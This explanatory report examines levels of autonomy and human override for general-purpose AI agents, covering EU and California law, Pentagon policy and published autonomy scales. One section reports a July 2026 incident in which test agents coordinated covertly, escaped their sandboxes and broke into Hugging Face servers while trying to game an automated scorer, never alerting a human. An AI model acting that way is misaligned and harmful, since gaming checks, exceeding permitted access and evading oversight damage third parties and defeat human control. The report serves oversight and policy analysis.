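# Levels of autonomy and human override requirements for general-purpose AI systems

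## What autonomy and override mean for a general-purpose system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment system. An organisation that uses one has to decide what the agent may do on its own and how people can stop or correct it. Engineers have long experience with both problems in lifts, aircraft and factory robots. General-purpose systems make both harder because they can attempt almost any task someone can describe, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Safeguards also have to cover mistakes by the people who supervise the agent. Eventually, the organisation will want to know what evidence would justify letting the agent work unsupervised.

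### Autonomy, agency and capability

The word "agent" has no standard meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions that two leading AI companies use. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The word can refer to a program that calls one tool on request or to one that pursues a goal through many steps. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent report on a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

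*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision by developers about how far an agent operates without its user's involvement. The same model with the same tools can be designed to ask about every step or about none. The paper's "user" may be another AI agent, though, so an agent that answers to a second agent counts as less autonomous than one that answers to nobody. This definition is too loose for human override, because two agents can check each other while no person is watching. The relevant measure is how far a system acts without a *person's* involvement.

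Agency, in the practical sense, is the range of actions that a system's tools and permissions allow it to take. (Philosophers use the word for the capacity to act intentionally.) Capability is how well a system can perform tasks, whatever its permissions.

Feng and colleagues give cases in which an agent's level of autonomy differs from its level of agency or capability. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums without supervision, has high autonomy and very low agency. An agent that scores well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action is highly capable but has little autonomy. An operator worried about risk can therefore remove tools or add points at which the agent must ask, without waiting for a better model. The published scales of autonomy mostly grade how large a role remains for the person.

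### An invented example

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and databases. The example and its numbers are invented. The agent installs updates, restarts services, moves data and clears out old files, taking 10,000 actions a day in all. Engineers can undo most of these with little effort or expense. But 200 a day, or 73,000 a year, are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects with acceptable effort or expense. Deleting the last copy of a customer database is one such action.

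In the agent's first version, 1 in 1,000 of the irreversible actions would do serious damage if nothing stopped them, and each case would cost $100,000. That would be 73 cases and $7.3 million a year. The company will tolerate one case in ten years.

The company could have a person approve all 10,000 actions and lose most of what it wanted the agent for. It could also let the agent run and accept the damage. Anything in between requires the company to decide which actions the agent may take alone, who can stop it and how quickly, and what will block a disastrous command from a tired engineer. The company then has to show that the arrangement reduces 73 cases a year to one in ten years.

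### Approval, override, halt and interlock

Approval is a person's consent, given before an agent acts. For example, an agent might propose deleting a database and wait until an engineer agrees.

An override is any action an authorised person takes to stop, pause, redirect, replace or reverse what the system is doing. An engineer overrides the agent by telling it to leave the customer tables alone, taking over a data migration halfway, or restoring files it removed. A halt is an override that ends the system's activity. Halting can itself cause harm. If the agent stops while moving a database between two machines, each may hold only half the records, and the company's software may work with neither. People who design a halt therefore need to know a safe state, a condition in which they can leave the system without it causing further harm.

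An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions are met, no matter who orders it. For example, a storage system might block the deletion of any database that has no recent backup, whether the order comes from an AI agent or the chief engineer. An approval requirement doesn't protect against mistakes by the approver, who can misread the request or approve it without reading it.

For the 200 irreversible actions a day, an override that comes after the deletion is too late. Any safeguard has to work before the action completes, so it must be an approval, an interlock or a very fast halt.

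### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the older discussion, especially about weapons, uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot continue without their input, and "on the loop" if the system acts on its own while they watch and can step in. "Out of the loop" means the system acts with no person involved. Roughly, a person in the loop gives approvals and a person on the loop can override the system.

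A system has many loops, so a human can be in one and out of another. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it when the missile guides itself to the target. Similarly, an engineer who approves the invented agent's weekly maintenance plan is in the loop for the plan but out of it for the 70,000 actions that follow.

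Officials also misread US policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that the policy required a human within the decision cycle for an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites his remark as an example of how people misread the policy, which has no such rule. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the concept of a human in the loop worked for simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones.

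The phrase "a human in the loop" is handy, but it is not very informative without details of which decision the human makes, how long they have to make it, and whether a refusal would change anything.

### Oversight and control

Oversight means watching and judging what a system does, while control means being able to change what happens. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulations and standards for using the words interchangeably, and draw on the literature on company boards to distinguish them. That literature defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as monitoring other people's activities without doing things directly. Manheim and Homewood place control before or during a system's operation, and oversight either afterwards or in policy and governance, though they also count some live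 monitoring as oversight.

Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. An alarm that flags unusual behaviour is useless unless someone who receives it can act. Where errors are easy to reverse, reviewing actions afterwards may be enough. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes catch a fraud late and still reverse the transaction. Having someone read the invented agent's logs every morning protects adequately against misplaced files, but hardly at all against the loss of a database.

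A human supervisor also has to understand what the system is doing. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do. (Tests and formal proofs can still check such changes.) They are equally wary of having an employee approve decisions that a computer has in effect already made. In their view, stating that a human is in the loop demonstrates nothing, so the developer has to argue for each risk that the supervision is sufficient. The developer could do this within a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

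The boundary between the two is partly a choice. If an automated production line has a human inspector at the end, managers can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine, or describe the line and inspector as one system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood accept either description if the managers state how the supervision works and what it is for.

### Why a general-purpose system is harder to bound

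Some machines are safe with no person watching. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers work out beforehand every condition that matters and build in the limits. Automatic flight guidance operates within a specified range of altitude, speed and weather, and pilots monitor it. A lift moves only between set floors in a shaft, and its doors must be shut before it moves. Drawing on control theory, Manheim and Homewood say that, in general, people can control a system they know if they have enough feedback about what it is doing. They think that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action, at least until research on provable models of the world succeeds.

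A general-purpose agent makes that condition hard to meet for several reasons. One is that its tasks are open-ended. "Reduce our storage costs" is a reasonable instruction to the invented agent, but no engineer could list every sequence of commands that might follow.

A general-purpose system's tools change after release. A permission makes sense only within an operating domain, meaning the stated tasks, tools, data and conditions to which it applies. A company that connects its server agent to a payment system has taken the agent outside that domain. A change of use can also take a system outside its domain, even without any technical change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on an occupant who can take over in heavy rain. This arrangement fails when the car carries only children. Pulling over to await instructions fails if the car is making deliveries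 with nobody inside to notice the problem.

An operator can run thousands of instances of one model at the same time, and stopping most of them does not stop the system. AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas a lift may keep the same motor for decades. Evidence about the old model's behaviour may not hold for the new one.

One response is for developers to limit the agent's environment by running it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with few tools and restricted network access, to contain its actions. OpenAI was relying on such sandboxes in July 2026.

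### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws in software. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The main independent account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its infrastructure. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model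 that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that no one could solve by the permitted route, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. This interest was the primary motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because AI models did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. Neither effort was necessary, because the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, as they believed it would. They could have received full marks by submitting answers they had already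 worked out by cheating.

The incident makes agency harder to separate from capability. These agents formally had very little agency, but they were capable enough to acquire more, and the limits OpenAI had set no longer matched what they could do.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

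People noticed signs early, but METR's investigation did not cover how they responded, so this account of the response relies on OpenAI's. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not learn of the board's significance. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They had oversight, and the company could have halted the run, but nobody did. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

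During the attack, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from running. OpenAI was not using its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the expanded monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company identified the agents as its own the next day.

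Halting everything took longer still. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating that alert. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it is building tools to halt tests company-wide by type of agent or task. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, the agents went from a single compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours.

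## What laws and governments require

Several governments have passed or proposed laws requiring that people be able to supervise and stop AI systems. Engineers who build an override and inspectors who check it also need to know how much the system may do on its own, how quickly someone must be able to stop it, and how reliably the stop must work. The main European and American texts leave most of these decisions to the developer.

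### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI mainly as a product. It places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments.

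Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The article also lists what the deployer's supervisors must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

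The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. This requirement suits a system with one job, such as reading X-rays, because the provider can test it on X-rays and tell hospitals which kinds it misreads. The provider of a general-purpose agent can't describe its limits with the same confidence.

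Supervisors must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could arguably comply with a warning and some training, even if supervisors kept accepting bad recommendations. The requirement would also be difficult to enforce, because an authority would need to know the right decision to show that a supervisor deferred to the machine too readily. For many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody can establish that.

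Supervisors must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. For a credit score, an explanation might list the factors that lowered it. An agent's output may be thousands of commands, and a supervisor has to work out their combined effect.

One of the two override clauses in Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets a person decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The person therefore makes the final decision when the system only recommends an action. The clause gives much less control when an agent acts directly, because nobody can disregard a payment that the agent has already sent. Article 14 does not generally require a system to wait for approval before acting.

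Under the other clause, a person can intervene or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The drafters did not limit how long the system can take to halt after someone presses the button, or specify whether one button has to stop every running copy. The provider also has to work out what a safe state would be, which is fairly clear for a robot arm but much less so for a half-finished database change.

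Article 14 requires human approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

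Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions autonomy only as something the provider should take into account. It sets no scale of autonomy, and no response time or required success rate for the stop function. Article 9 comes closer to a reliability requirement, since it makes providers test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. A provider could, for example, require its stop function to work in 999 of 1,000 trials, but the Act leaves the choice of metric and threshold to the provider.

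Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but standards for checking human oversight were still under development in April 2025, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has written a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the June 2024 text of the Act. Such a guideline can help providers understand the article but cannot add to their legal duties.

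### Which systems Article 14 covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose may appear on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing, border control and the safety of critical infrastructure. Listed systems can be exempt if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, and do not profile people.

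Most general-purpose agents fall outside both groups when a company buys them, and the server agent in the invented example would probably stay outside them. The closest entry on the list covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's July 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation do not count. Article 14 may therefore never apply to an agent that deletes a company's only customer database.

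If a company uses a general-purpose AI system for a new, high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, the EU AI Act treats that company as the system's provider. The company must then design the system for human oversight, even though it may have no access to the underlying model and may know little about how the original developer could stop the model.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's stated reasons include delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would assess compliance. As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet.

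### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, the trained models on which companies build chatbots and agents. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from parts of this. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The rules for general-purpose models do not require a stop button, although a provider might decide that it needs one to reduce the risk of losing control.

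More detail appears in the Code of Practice, which providers can sign and follow to show compliance, and in the European Commission's guidelines. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that neither document binds companies or courts. But OpenAI has signed the Code, and the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. LawAI calls the two documents together the most authoritative reading of the Act available until a court rules. The Code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, and gives them between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm, to make a first report of a serious incident. These deadlines apply only to informing the authorities, so a company could meet all of them and still take weeks to halt its agents.

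The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. This is the closest thing in EU law to a shutdown power, but it covers the sale and supply of models, so it would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

### California from SB 1047 to the "kill switch" order

California is home to many of the largest AI companies, so its laws matter well beyond the state. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training any model that would take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant ending the training and stopping every copy and modified version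 the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill would have required developers to describe the conditions under which they would shut a model down and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It set no time limit beyond "promptly" and no test of whether the shutdown worked, although outside auditors would have checked developers' safeguards, according to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025.

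Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Part of that objection applies to shutdown duties generally, because a model's size is a poor guide to how much damage one copy can do with administrator access.

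Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose advice led to *California SB 53* (2025). A later State Assembly analysis describes the law as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The law does not require them to be able to shut the model down.

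SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the codified text available from Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents breaking into another company's servers would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt.

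After the summer's incidents, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (18 September 2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the law. One would require a "kill switch" for frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones), with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Another would widen the definition of reportable incidents to include the recent losses of control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

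Repeated verification would improve on SB 1047. A developer might demonstrate a shutdown once, then add data centres or change how its agents run, and nobody would know whether the switch still shut everything down. But the order did not specify how often the verifier should test the switch or how many failures would be acceptable. Approving verifiers will also take time, since the order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its approval criteria.

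### The November 2026 recommendations

California published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts introduced in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). One of them, the former White House official Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

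One of the report's two separate recommendations on shutdown concerns companies' ability to shut down their models. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, describes this as a duty for developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency.

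State officials would be able to order the immediate shutdown of a system they consider dangerous. According to Lost Coast Outpost, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would have the first chance to act.

Other recommendations would help the state decide when to use the power. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. The state would license independent auditors, could revoke their licences, and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. That pressure gives auditors some reason not to give a company's kill switch a failing grade.

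The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature from January to enact what he calls "real shutdown authority".

### The dispute over state shutdown power

The case for the power is that only a developer can stop its own agents, and it may have commercial reasons to delay or may judge the danger differently from the people at risk. During the July attack, Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could end the runs. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' statements, Becerra writes that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomes the authority to issue emergency orders and to require corrective action, which would give officials an option short of a shutdown. Charlie Bullock of LawAI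 had expected the kill-switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but found the report useful on how emergency powers should work.

One objection is that the state would usually know less than the developer, and later. In July, OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own, so the difficulty was not a refusal. A 48-hour reporting deadline starting when it found out would have brought in the state on 22 July, long after the break-in. If the law had counted the agents' message board as a reportable incident, and the 48 hours had started at the alert of 27 June, the state would have received a report about a week before the company resumed the tests. Under the 15-day rule, the report could have waited until 12 July. The definition of an incident may therefore matter as much as the power to order a shutdown.

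Officials can also be wrong to order a shutdown. Businesses build popular models into customer service, software and perhaps hospital administration, so stopping a model everywhere could do more harm than the fault that prompted the order. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to consider this risk before acting. A mistaken order would do less harm if it stopped only one version of a model or one type of task, but developers could carry out such an order only if they had already built the means to do so.

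Officials might also misuse the power to order a shutdown. A federal ruling on 27 August 2026, summarised by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), gives this worry some support. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the court found that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The case involved a different power and a different government, but a shutdown order could punish a company more quickly than a label can. A California statute would need to specify which official may sign an order, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and how soon a judge can review it. Review before a shutdown would protect the company better but could take longer than the emergency lasts. The usual compromise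 in emergency law is to let the order take effect at once and hold a hearing within days.

Finally, no order affects copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. This limits the power, but it is still useful because the developers of the most capable closed models keep them on machines they own or rent.

These objections apply mainly to the authority to order a shutdown. The duty to demonstrate a shutdown is easier to defend because it helps whoever decides to stop the system, including the developer. A governor's order would not have helped OpenAI find the last running version of its research model any sooner in July. A law could also reasonably set a time limit for shutdowns, since OpenAI reported in November that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

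### The US federal position

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start without standards to judge against, and whether they ever test that a system can be halted will depend on those standards.

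*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares the main proposals in Congress for binding AI rules. None has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws.

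A check before release would come too late for a model that causes harm during testing, as happened in July. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this while someone could still stop the model. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a power to block a model falls short of requiring that a named person be able to halt it within a stated time.

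### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about autonomy than any of the civilian texts. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows for weapons that choose their own targets, because the judgment may lie in the decision to send the weapon to a certain area for a certain time, with no person approving each shot.

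The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous but lets a person step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase sets a response time without giving a number of seconds, because the designer must estimate how fast the damage would grow and make the override faster. The same wording would suit a server agent better than "promptly" does.

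US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. It sets no maximum failure rate, so the reviewers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Statements on human control in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham has not proposed a required response time or a duty to test, though negotiators could add either to the agreement.

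Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of joint "guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both governments confirmed it, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on the day before.

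## Scales for describing how much a system may do alone

Among the laws and policies above, the Pentagon's three weapon categories come closest to a scale of autonomy. Researchers have published many fuller scales since the 1970s. Most run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, but they measure different things: who makes the decision, who takes over after a failure, how the user can step in, or what an organisation has permitted.

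### Ten levels for undersea robots

One of the oldest scales comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. In slightly simplified form:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
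2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
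8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

At level 5, the computer waits for an answer, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless someone objects. If the hypothetical server agent announced a deletion at 3 a.m. at level 6, it would delete the database if no one was awake to object. Developers also need to specify how long "plenty of time" is before they can implement it.

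Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. This difference matters if an engineer can still correct the result, but none of the three levels offers any protection if the action is irreversible.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which divides a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. On its own, the invented agent could measure disk use and forecast when a disk will fill up, but it could only suggest which files to delete.

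This division is harder to apply to a language model, which may read a log, interpret it and pick a command in a single step. The division can also make an approver look more independent than they are. If the agent gathers and analyses all the information, the engineer who approves a deletion may see only what the agent reported.

### Who takes over when a car cannot cope

The best-known scale is J3016, an engineering standard from SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

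At levels 3 and 4, the system drives only within an operating domain that the manufacturer specifies, such as motorways in dry weather below 60 km/h. A level 5 system can drive anywhere a competent human driver could.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, the person or mechanism that takes over when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. At level 3 the fallback is a person, who doesn't have to watch the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At level 4 the fallback is the car itself, which must reach a safe state without help, for example by stopping at the roadside.

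Both ideas are useful for AI agents. A company that names an on-call engineer as the fallback should check that the engineer can respond in time to prevent harm. If they can't, the fallback has to be automatic. An automatic fallback may be harder to design for an agent than for a car, which can usually stop fairly safely at the roadside.

The fallback rule can change when people adapt SAE's scale. Lassiter and Bent summarise a version for AI agents that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based on SAE's levels. At its level 4, the system can do every task alone in certain circumstances, and the person or organisation it works for keeps oversight in all others. SAE's level 4 leaves the fallback to the machine instead. A buyer who knew only the car scale might wrongly conclude that a level 4 agent needs nobody on call.

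### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent, which keeps the same model and tools and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and may offer suggestions | Directs the whole job; the agent takes no action without a request or approval |
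| 2. Collaborator | Works on some tasks while the user works on others | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and carries out long tasks, asking the user for advice | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its work directly |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or an action that needs consent | Says beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
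| 5. Observer | Makes every decision and finds ways around obstacles | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch that stops everything |

A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. A level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user only to approve or reject it. A level 5 agent delivers the finished report.

Feng and colleagues say that a level 3 agent may lack a means of direct takeover, which would be a serious loss. Suppose an engineer sees a level 3 agent copying customer records to the wrong machine. As a consultant, the user's role at this level, the engineer can pause the agent and send it a message, but may not be able to finish the copy by hand. If the agent misunderstood the original instruction, it may misunderstand the correction too. A developer could still provide direct takeover at level 3, since an agent can plan long tasks and still let people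 take over.

The off-switch at level 5 stops all activity, so the user can't halt one bad task and let the others reach a safe state. Feng and colleagues think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it might be useful where the material is so complex that users would introduce errors, or where the agent runs in a closed environment. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 weakens the argument for using level 5 in closed environments.

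A higher level of autonomy does not always mean much more risk. Feng and colleagues judge that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. They also worry that the people giving approval will stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level, which an outside body could use to certify the maximum autonomy an agent may have. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required score, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks, offering approvals, then advice, then closer involvement until the agent passes. This method fits poorly with their view of autonomy as a design choice, because a weak agent could score as less autonomous than a strong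 one even if developers gave both the same freedom. The result also would not show whether a user can pause the agent.

Other scales use the same words differently. In a scale by Morris and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user's role at level 3. The OECD's scale has four levels, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts with no human involvement. A contract that specifies "level 3" or "consultant" therefore needs to name the scale.

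### Permission separate from capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that ExxonMobil staff developed for reviewing the company's agents. It rates what a system can do (C1 to C5) separately from what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). The paper compares this to employment, where someone may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

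At A1, the agent carries out a single task when a person calls it. At A2, it only gives advice. At A3, it does multi-step work under supervision, and each action must be approved, be reversible or come with measures to limit the harm. At A4, people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. At A5, people set policies and the agent makes all decisions within them.

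The capability rating sets the highest permission that reviewers can consider. Reviewers then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

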